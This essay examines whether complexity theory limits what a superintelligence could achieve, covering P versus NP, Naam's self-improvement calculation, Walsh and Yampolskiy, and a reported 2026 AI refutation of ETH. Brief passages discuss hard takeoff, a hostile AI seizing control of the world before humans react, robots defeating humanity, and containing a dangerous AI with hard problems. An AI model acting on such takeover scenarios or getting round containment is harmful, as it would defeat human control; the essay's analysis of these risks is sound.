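# Are there useful limits to superintelligence? Evolution, simplified problems and computational complexity

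## What a limit on intelligence would have to show

Superintelligence is hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans, and researchers disagree about how much such a system could do with its extra ability. Some sceptics hold that it would gain little, because the problems that matter are too hard for any mind or because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead. Much of the support for this limit argument comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

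A parcel company faces a small version of the question every morning when it plans its deliveries. A round trip through 20 addresses can visit them in about 60 million billion orders, and each extra address multiplies that number. Nobody knows a method that is sure to find the shortest route in every large network within a reasonable time, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists. But the company only needs a cheaper plan than its rival's. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the limit argument, the writer Gwern Branwen observes that a shipping firm able to remove the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its planning would have a major advantage, since shipping is one of its largest costs and its profit is only a few per cent of revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has revenue of $100 million, spends $60 million on deliveries and keeps $3 million as profit.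 Cutting delivery costs by 2 per cent would save $1.2 million and raise profit by 40 per cent.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

A definition that suits the question comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, recounts that they drew it from a collection of 70 earlier definitions by psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers. In their formal version an agent acts step by step, and after each step it receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is its expected reward added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

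Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. The measure depends only on results, so an agent that reaches its goals by inhuman means, or without anything people would recognise as thought, scores just as well.

Sotala quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher and more concrete standard. Its superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The study excludes systems such as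 AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else. In what follows, a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Three claims about a ceiling

Someone who says intelligence has a limit may mean that a ceiling exists somewhere, that it lies near the human level, or that intelligence between the human level and the ceiling would have little practical use. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

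Nobody disputes that intelligence has some limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, and an experiment on a living body takes as long as the body takes to respond. There is also a mathematical limit. In Legg and Hutter's framework, a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real systems can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues accordingly describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The speed of light, for example, was the same for *Homo erectus*, who could do far less than we can.

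The claim that the ceiling is near the human level needs a further argument. Some tasks do have a ceiling that low. A ten-year-old who has worked out noughts and crosses never loses, and no superintelligence could improve on that. The dispute is over how many important tasks are like this. Sotala accepts that there are real limits to prediction, but points out that this does not imply humans are anywhere close to them. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near the human level, at least where many systems work together, because digital systems can run faster on better hardware, copy themselves exactly and pool what each copy learns.

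A sceptic can grant all of this and still maintain that intelligence above the human level would bring little benefit, even if the limit could be very high. Sotala finds an argument of this kind in earlier work by Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence. According to this argument, past a certain point an agent in an unpredictable environment must use exponentially more resources to evaluate the growing number of things that might happen, so extra intelligence helps less and less.

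A useful limit on intelligence would keep a superintelligence from achieving much more than humans can. It would be enough to show that the limit is close to human intelligence, or that the possible improvements beyond human intelligence are worth little, but not merely that a limit exists.

Route planning shows that a ceiling on one well-defined task need not be a ceiling on what a company wants to achieve. The ceiling on the task is the shortest possible route, which nobody can beat. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest on a map problem with 1,904,711 cities. The sceptic is right that the ceiling is close for that problem, since no planner could shorten the tour by more than that. But real deliveries also involve traffic, time slots and drivers' hours, where there may well be more room for improvement, and a company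 can move its depots or change what it promises customers.

### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Complexity theorists describe a problem by the size of its input, n, and ask how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with n. For a delivery round, n is the number of addresses. A method has polynomial growth if its steps increase like a fixed power of n, such as n or n², and exponential growth if they increase like 2ⁿ, which doubles with every address added. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would finish n² steps in a tiny fraction of a second, but would need about 40,000 years for 2ⁿ steps.

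Faster hardware does little to help the 2ⁿ method. On a machine a thousand times as fast, the n² method can handle about 3,200 addresses in the time it used to need for 100, but the 2ⁿ method can handle only 110. The main intuition behind the limit argument is that a cleverer mind would help as little as the faster machine does. The comparison is not quite fair, because these growth rates belong to particular methods and a cleverer mind might find a different one. Showing that a problem itself is hard requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

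The two standard examples are the travelling salesman problem and 3-SAT. The travelling salesman problem, which the parcel company faces, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with a list of variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

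In both cases a proposed answer is much easier to check than to find. Anyone can check whether a given setting satisfies every condition on a list, or add up the distances in a given round to see whether they total less than 300 kilometres. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial method solves on every input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial method can check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

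A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians prove this by translating one problem into another, for instance by showing how to rewrite any problem in NP as a 3-SAT puzzle that isn't much larger. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that tens of thousands of problems translate into one another in this way, so either all of them have a fast method or none does.

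No one has proved whether P equals NP. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two differ, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96 per cent. If they do differ, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Even if they are equal, the polynomial-time method might be too slow to use, since n to the power of 1,000 is also a polynomial.

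### What the theorems leave out

These hardness results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. A method counts as fast only if it is fast on every input, so a problem can be NP-hard because of inputs that hardly anyone meets. Programs that solve 3-SAT-type logic puzzles are routinely used in computer security and theorem proving. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a 2012 study by Jussi Rintanen in which one such program solved a planning problem with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million conditions. The number of possible settings of those variables has more than 125,000 digits. Large travelling salesman problems have also been solved exactly, including one with 85,900 cities.

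In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow tells a student that people now have to look for hard instances because they seldom run into them naturally. The main exception is cryptography, where people deliberately build problems whose typical cases are hard. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what a proof that P equals NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. This is one expert's impression and not a survey, but it means that anyone who argues that computational complexity would limit a superintelligence has to show that the problems that would matter to it are hard in the cases that actually come up.

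Growth rates also leave out actual running times. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture from 1999 that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The new algorithms are still far from polynomial, and they don't help with the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store a larger input. Many other theoretical results relied on ETH, but its refutation did not make any practical problem faster to solve.

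A proof that exact answers are hard to find may not apply to approximate ones. Finding the shortest route in the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but a company may be content with a route that is 1 per cent longer. Accepting an approximate answer makes some hard problems easy. For others, theorists have proved hardness of approximation, which means that even a nearly correct answer is as hard to find, in the worst case, as an exact one.

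Some problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer on every input, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will stop or run for ever.

### The replies, and why the answer matters

There are two standard replies to the argument for a limit on intelligence. The evolution reply is that natural selection favours reproducing with few resources, not maximal intelligence, so human ability is not the upper limit. The simplification reply is that an agent can avoid a hard problem by changing either the question it answers or the world the question is about.

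The evolution argument bears on whether the limit on intelligence is close to the human level. Even if it succeeds completely, a sceptic can still maintain that intelligence above that level would be worth little. The simplification reply addresses this second claim, and it could hold even if every conjecture behind the hardness theorems were proved.

How dangerous advanced AI could be depends partly on whether there is a useful limit to intelligence. Sotala argues that managing the risks requires knowing how capable AI systems might eventually become, and how quickly. A system able to take control of the world before anyone can react calls for very different preparations from one that improves over many decades and never gets far past the human level. If there is a useful limit, a hostile AI would resemble a hostile government or company, which other people can hope to understand and outmanoeuvre,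 but they may have no such hope if there isn't one.

In such a conflict, an AI would only need to outperform its human opponents, much as the parcel company only needs to outperform its rival. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's point that robots could defeat humanity with better imperfect rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, and would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. A useful limit would not make AI harmless either. Software no cleverer than a person could still run in millions of copies, and enough copies might change the world a good deal without any of them solving a problem that a human could not.

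## The argument that hard problems cap what a superintelligence can do

The limit argument grew out of a dispute about how fast AI could improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs an even cleverer one, which then designs another. Some later writers imagined this taking days or even minutes, and called it a hard takeoff. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam called this almost certainly wrong, because the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. The piece first appeared in early 2014, as one of his two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, and he later revised it. Other writers have since used the same mathematics against other fears about AI.

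### Four versions of the argument

Naam's main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when the field began, yet chemists still can't simulate most molecules exactly. That would require solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and crudest approximations take work that grows with the square of the system's size. Naam suspects that designing a mind is a problem of this kind or worse. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, he made the more general point that exponentially more computing power yields "something like linear progress" on NP-hard problems.

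That is a fair description of any method that takes 2ⁿ steps, but the chemistry is better evidence about exact answers than about what chemists can achieve, since they get a good deal of use out of the approximations. (Protein folding, another problem on Naam's list, comes up in *Answering an easier question*.)

Naam also points to companies such as Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better chips. Those chips then help to design the next ones. If self-improvement were as easy as a hard takeoff requires, the time Intel's chips took to double in power should have shrunk, but it stayed roughly constant. This counts against a sudden explosion but doesn't support a useful limit, since doubling every two years multiplies performance about a thousandfold in twenty years.

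In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, discusses what hard problems mean for jobs. He recalls that NASA still employed people to do its arithmetic by hand in the early years of space flight. Electronic computers took over that work, but NASA now has far more programmers and mathematicians than it ever had human calculators, because faster machines opened up new kinds of problems that people had to work out how to approach. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. Myhrvold concludes that, at least for now, people who can push back the boundary of hard problems need not worry about finding work.

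The theorems don't support that conclusion. A problem that is hard for every possible algorithm is no easier for a mathematician, so its hardness is no reason to employ a person instead of a machine. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that chess and Go, Myhrvold's examples of what AI can do, have the same kind of hardness that he expects to protect mathematics. The history of demand for mathematicians is better evidence for his view, but machines could not do the mathematicians' part of the work during that period. Two AI companies pushed back the boundary that he expected to keep people employed when they refuted ETH in October 2026.

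Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives the most careful version of the four. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) offers six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. One is that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. Suppose computing power doubles every two years and a factory manager plans the day by trying every possible order for a list of jobs. Going from 20 jobs to 21 multiplies the work by 21, so it takes nearly nine years of progress before the longer list can be searched in the same time. Going from 100 to 101 takes more than thirteen years. No amount of progress would be enough to solve an undecidable problem.

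Walsh accepts that most of these results concern the worst case, and that AI programs often get around them with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. But heuristics have limits too, and Walsh expects there to be classes of problems that a superhuman intelligence could not solve well, "even approximately". This argument is harder to answer than Naam's because Walsh anticipates the reply that an approximate solution would be enough. But Walsh does not name an important task that belongs to one of these classes.

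The most recent of the four is by Keith Adams, who helped start FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, in 2013. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) objects to the vocabulary of the debate. Adams argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate what a given amount of it could do, so arguments about superintelligence are only exchanges of intuitions. Hardness, however, has a precise meaning and settled theorems that apply to every possible solver. Cryptographers protect a message by forcing an attacker to solve a hard problem, and Adams suggests that engineers could try to contain a dangerous AI the same way. Even if they don't, Adams expects the AI to run into enough naturally hard problems to contain it.

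Legg and Hutter's formula is an attempt at the definition that Adams says is missing. But no computer can calculate it exactly, so the complaint still has some force for testing real systems. The comparison with cryptography is less convincing, because nobody makes the problems in business or war hard on purpose, as cryptographers do with codes. Even a good code blocks only one way of getting at a secret. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without solving the hard problem, such as intercepting computers in the post to add bugs, tapping the cables between data centres and obtaining keys by legal order.

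None of these four writers concludes that a superintelligence would make little difference. Naam told Dvorsky that smarter-than-human AI would "change our world a lot". In 2016 Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, though he thought its effects might be less dramatic than people hoped or feared. Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, says that if P and NP differ, they differ for every possible reasoner, but he grants that intelligence could far exceed ours. The argument needs several more steps to show that hard problems place a useful limit on superintelligence.

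### The argument step by step

*Complexity no Bar to AI* supplies the missing steps in order to attack them. Slightly shortened, the argument runs as follows, with the later sections that test each step:

1. Most of the tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse. (See *What hardness theorems rule out*. On whether an agent could avoid such tasks, see *Answering an easier question* and *Making the world easier to predict and control*.)
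2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small. (See *What hardness theorems rule out* and *Problems an agent cannot simplify*.)
3. So the best possible agent solves only slightly larger cases than people do. (See *What hardness theorems rule out* and, on how close people are to the ceiling, the two sections on evolution.)
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly larger reward. (See *How much ability above the human level is worth*.)
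5. Slightly larger rewards have only small effects in the long run. (See *How much ability above the human level is worth*.)
6. If each AI has only a small effect, all of them together have only a small effect. (See *How much ability above the human level is worth*.)
7. So AI will change little.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the argument depends on every premise, and Branwen considers each of the first five doubtful or false. This version comes from an opponent of the argument, so a sceptic may fairly repair it. For instance, the first premise is stronger than it needs to be. The argument would still work if only a few tasks were hard, provided that nobody could gain much power without solving them.

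The human level enters the argument only at step 3, and complexity theory doesn't establish how close people already are to the largest cases that anyone could solve. *Complexity no Bar to AI* satirizes this gap with a parable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons. One assures the other that a creature with more neurons would gain almost nothing, because finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult and many important problems are even harder. The worm may be right about mazes, but its reasoning would wrongly imply that humans have no great advantage over worms.

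A sceptic could reply that people differ from worms in kind, because we can write things down, build computers and pass on what we learn. Extra intelligence may matter much less once a species can do all that, but this is a claim about human beings and needs its own evidence.

### What happens when a mind builds its successor

Of these writers, only Naam puts numbers on the argument, in a calculation about self-improvement. He assumes that building a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and that a mind of intelligence I can do I units. The team that built the first AI has a combined intelligence of 1, and the AI is twice as capable as the team. It can therefore do 2 units of work, enough to build a successor of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 71 per cent of its own level. In the original version of his post, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam rounds the figure to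 70 per cent and comments, "That's not escape velocity."

Each new mind's intelligence is the square root of its builder's, so the sequence runs 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and falls towards 1, the level at which the human team started.

There is a mistake in this. By the same rule the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built a mind of intelligence 1, and yet it built one of 2. In the updated post Naam has different figures. The first AI now builds a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19 per cent, and the process tops out at a doubling. These numbers follow if every mind can do four units of work for each unit of its intelligence. The human team then has 4 units to spend, which is exactly what a mind of intelligence 2 costs. In general, if a mind can do k units of work for each unit of intelligence, then

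I(next) = √(k · I)

and the sequence always levels off at k, because a mind of intelligence k has just enough work in it to build its equal. With k = 4 the sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4.

So the ceiling depends on k, which measures how much work a mind does before its successor is due, not how hard a mind is to design. If each mind works twice as long, k doubles and the line of successors levels off at 8 instead of 4. A hundred copies working together with perfect efficiency would raise the ceiling to 400. They would probably duplicate some of each other's work, an effect that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models, but even if they did only ten times the work of one copy, the ceiling would be 40. If the hardware supply doubled with each generation, there would be no ceiling while that continued, and intelligence would eventually double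 with each generation too. Naam acknowledges in his second post, as quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that his calculations leave out general improvements in hardware.

The formula also assumes that every mind designs its successor from scratch. Branwen objects that an AI would never have to build something stupider than itself, since it could copy itself perfectly with almost no work. If it starts from the copy and only has to work on the improvement, going from intelligence I to a higher level J takes J² − I² units of work. Even with k = 1, where the original sequence fell back to the human level, the minds now improve from 2 to 2.45, 2.91 and 3.37, and continue to gain about half a unit each time.

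| Assumption | First AI | Next | Next | Next | Next | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from nothing, k = 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.04 | Sinks to 1 |
| Start from nothing, k = 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 | Levels off at 4 |
| Start from nothing, k = 8 (twice the working time) | 2 | 4.00 | 5.66 | 6.73 | 7.34 | Levels off at 8 |
| Start from nothing, k = 4 at first and doubles each time | 2 | 2.83 | 4.76 | 8.72 | 16.71 | Roughly doubles each time |
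| Improve a copy, k = 1 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.91 | 3.37 | 3.84 | Gains about 0.5 each time |

Difficulty grows quadratically in every row, so quadratic growth alone does not produce a ceiling. A ceiling also requires that the amount of work per unit of intelligence stay fixed and that each mind start from nothing. Neither assumption is realistic for software.

Naam thought the work required might well rise exponentially, which would be a much more serious obstacle. If each extra unit of intelligence doubles the total work, a mind of intelligence I takes 2 to the power of I units of work to build. Even if the minds build on copies of themselves with k = 1, going from level 10 to level 11 takes about 100 rounds of work, and going from level 20 to level 21 takes about 50,000. Progress would never stop completely, but a sceptic could reasonably call this slowdown a useful limit. Rapidly growing hardware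 could still overcome it, since each doubling of the available work would allow roughly one more level.

Nobody has measured which of these curves is right. Naam proposes the squared curve "by analogy" with chemistry, but nothing in the chemistry shows that minds follow the same rule. As Forethought points out, researchers also have no agreed scale for intelligence, and changing the scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A chart that accompanied Naam's second post defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. That gives the numbers a meaning, but a ceiling of 4 on this scale would not show what the mind could do in medicine or war.

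The calculation is a stronger argument against a hard takeoff, its original target. If the work required grows quadratically and the supply of hardware is fixed, none of the sequences accelerates for long. Forethought proves a related result, that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the gains in each round. The writer William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, estimates how long a round might take. Suppose the first human-level AI fills 10,000 computers and wants to try 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea needs 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests, the AI will need 1.4 years to try them all.

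Hertling therefore agrees with Naam that there will be no hard takeoff, but doesn't think this makes much difference in the long run. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that once needed 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and only one after twenty. The original 10,000 machines could then run 10,000 copies of the AI, or run a single copy up to 10,000 times faster. None of the copies needs to be cleverer than the first. Hertling's expectation that hardware would keep improving at that pace for two decades was optimistic, but slower improvement would only delay the result.

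### Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answers Walsh's version directly in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had listed much the same six objections to runaway self-improvement a year before Walsh did. In the paper, he returns to them one by one and finds them weaker than they first appear.

Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but replies that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that impossible problems rule out superintelligence, but it doesn't address the view that the solvable problems still out of human reach aren't worth much.

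Yampolskiy's next argument is much weaker. He says that most limits from complexity theory apply only to our current models of computation, and that a machine could avoid them by switching to quantum computing or to some undiscovered form of hypercomputation, which could compute things no ordinary computer can. For a search through 2ⁿ possibilities, the best general quantum method takes about 2 to the power of n/2 steps. A quantum computer could therefore handle about twice as many variables in the same number of steps, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially. Nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer or whether physics allows one, and one could dismiss any limit by appealing to unknown machines. The argument also fits badly with Yampolskiy's earlier view, repeated in the same paper, that if P and NP differ, better solutions to certain problems will come from more hardware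 and not from higher intelligence.

The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh observes that a system could improve itself for ever and still gain little overall. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never gets beyond double the starting level. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. He is right about the mathematics, but this series grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so a machine that improved itself once a month following this series would need just over a thousand years to reach ten times its starting intelligence.

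## What hardness theorems rule out

The first three steps of the limit argument depend on hardness theorems. Some of these theorems are unconditional, but many hold only if a conjecture is true, and one of those conjectures, ETH, has already been disproved.

### Proven limits and conjectured ones

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. This is known as the halting problem, and no future discovery can overturn the result. Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's own code and does the opposite of whatever it predicts. If the prediction is "stops", the second program runs for ever, and if the prediction is "runs for ever", it stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

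Chess has an equally firm limit. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so theorists study a generalised game on boards of any size, with no rule that ends long games in a draw. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who wins this game from a given position takes exponential time. They showed how to rewrite any problem that an exponential-time method can solve as a chess position on a large enough board. Theorists already knew that some of those problems have no polynomial-time method, so generalised chess has none either. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983.

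Most of the results that sceptics cite are less secure. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but it lacks a polynomial method only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. ETH was a stronger conjecture. Even if P ≠ NP, there could still be a method for 3-SAT that takes about 2 to the power of √n steps, which ETH ruled out. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) uses this example to show how much room there is between polynomial and exponential growth. With 100 variables, such a method would take about a thousand steps instead of the 10³⁰ that exhaustive search needs. A sceptic who relies on the stronger conjecture gets a tighter limit but runs a greater risk of being wrong.

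### What even a proven limit leaves open

A hardness theorem describes how a problem's difficulty grows as the problem gets larger without limit, but doesn't give the size at which it becomes too hard. Draughts generalised to boards of any size takes exponential time, as generalised chess does. Ordinary draughts, played on an 8×8 board, has about 500 billion billion positions, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved it in 2007, in a project begun in 1989. They showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

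People have even solved an undecidable problem for every machine of a given size. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge worked out which Turing machines (minimal mathematical models of computers) with five states ever stop when they start on a blank tape. There are about 17 trillion of these machines, and the longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. This result is consistent with the halting theorem, which only rules out a method that works for machines of every size.

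A bigger board would soon be too much for Schaeffer's computers, and chess, which has vastly more positions than draughts, is still unsolved. There must be a practical limit somewhere. But the theorem doesn't show where it is, and the limit argument works only if the limit is close to what people can already do.

Exponential-time algorithms also differ greatly in how large a problem they can solve. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 1.618ⁿ steps, instead of the 2ⁿ needed for exhaustive search. Later algorithms reduced the base to about 1.31. In the worst case, and ignoring smaller factors, a computer that can run 2⁵⁰ steps (about a million billion) can handle 50 variables with exhaustive search, 72 with the 1985 algorithm and nearly 130 with the later ones.

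This matters for step 3 of the argument, that the best possible agent solves only slightly larger cases than people do. Faster hardware generally does let a fixed method solve only slightly larger cases. But a better method can multiply the size of the largest solvable case, and hardness theorems usually don't establish how many times this can happen. Even under ETH, the exponent only had to be at least some fixed fraction of n. If that fraction had been one millionth, ETH would have allowed a method that solved puzzles with a million variables in about two steps.

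Finally, these theorems compare an agent with perfection, not with its rivals. Neither people nor computers play chess perfectly. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, peaked at an Elo rating of 2882, while the best chess programs are rated above 3600 on the computer lists. The two scales don't match exactly, but a 700-point gap means that the stronger side should score about 98 per cent. In Go, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and a year later its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to none. The theorems on generalised chess and Go were over 30 years old by then, but they did not indicate how much better than people a machine could be.

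Aaronson's remark that hostile robots would only need better imperfect rules of thumb than ours describes what happened in chess and Go. Those games are unusually well suited to machines, since the rules are exact and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. That is a good reason not to expect machines to beat people by the same margin in politics or medicine, but the reason has to do with practice and feedback, not computational hardness.

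### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California, San Diego, proposed ETH in 1999. It is the hypothesis that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs with n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. Theorists valued it because they could derive many other limits from it. For example, the obvious way to find k people in a crowd of n who all know one another is to check every group of k, which takes roughly n^k steps. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, ETH implied that no method could reduce that exponent by much.

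A strong version, SETH, is roughly the claim that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method when the conditions in the puzzle can be long. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk applied it to a more everyday problem, counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one string of text or DNA into another. They proved that unless SETH is false, no method can be much faster than the standard one, in which the number of steps grows with the square of the length.

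On 16 October 2026 an unreleased Claude model at Anthropic found an algorithm that refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that the model produced 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, without human input. (In the title, o(n) means any quantity that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.) An OpenAI model independently found a similar result, and both companies announced their results on 26 October. Both algorithms do more than refuting ETH requires, because they count all the solutions to a puzzle instead of only deciding whether one exists.

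Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof can pass this check even if its formal statement differs from the intended theorem. Szeider examined OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Either bound refutes ETH, and therefore SETH.

Human experts struggled with the first version of the AI's proof, but they were able to understand and simplify it. Xu Yue (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead an outside effort to understand the proof. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo said that the first version OpenAI sent was completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. Other researchers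 simplified the argument within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

One of the early simplifications, by Shiva Kintali, shows most clearly what the theorem says. For any fraction ε, however small, it gives a method for 3-SAT with n variables and m conditions that takes at most

C · (n + m + 1)^c · 2^(εn)

steps, where C and c are fixed numbers that depend on ε. Anyone who wants an exponent of n/10, or n/1,000, can have it. The catch is in C, which can be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that the method with ε = 1/10 has a C of 2^1,000,000. Exhaustive search is then faster until the puzzle has more than 1.1 million variables, and by that point both methods need more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

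OpenAI's paper gives a single algorithm and a more exact bound. Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is 2 raised to a multiple of

n · (log log n) / √(log n)

The algorithm refutes ETH because the fraction after the n shrinks towards zero, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. The table shows the exponent at various sizes, assuming the unstated multiple is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. By comparison, exhaustive search has an exponent of n, and the 1985 algorithm has an exponent of about 0.69n.

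| Number of variables | Exponent in the new bound |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00n |
| About a million | 0.97n |
| 2⁸⁶, or about 10²⁶ | 0.69n |
| 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ | 0.50n |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ | 0.31n |

Even under these generous assumptions, the new bound is no better than exhaustive search at 65,536 variables, and it matches the 1985 algorithm only at about 10²⁶ variables.

The real algorithm is much worse at any size that anyone could use. Szeider found that it only tries every possibility below a threshold of 2^131,071, a number with 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. That threshold is for a faster version in an appendix. The version in the paper's main text is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10,000,000,000) variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives a threshold of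 10^10,000 variables for Anthropic's algorithm, which is smaller but still far too large for the algorithm to help a parcel company.

Naam's point about linear progress now needs a small qualification for 3-SAT, because the size of the largest solvable puzzle can in principle grow slightly faster than linearly. In practice, his description is as accurate as before.

The refutation is still a problem for sceptics. Until October 2026 a sceptic could have cited ETH as a limit on every possible mind, and many experts would have thought that reasonable. Much of the evidence for ETH was that clever people had looked for a better method for decades without finding one. Their failure is good evidence about what people can find, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable mind could find, which is the question in dispute. Any limit that rests on a conjecture supported in this way has the same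 weakness.

The refutation also doesn't show that practical limits are about to collapse. Backurs and Indyk's theorem no longer rules out a much faster way of comparing DNA, but someone would still have to find one. Knowing whether ETH is true or false doesn't let a company work out how large a puzzle it can solve.

### P versus NP after the refutation

The new algorithms don't refute P ≠ NP, because they take far more than polynomial time. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it by only two points. He raised it by one a month later, after the same two companies proved a hardness result that theorists had wanted since the 1970s.

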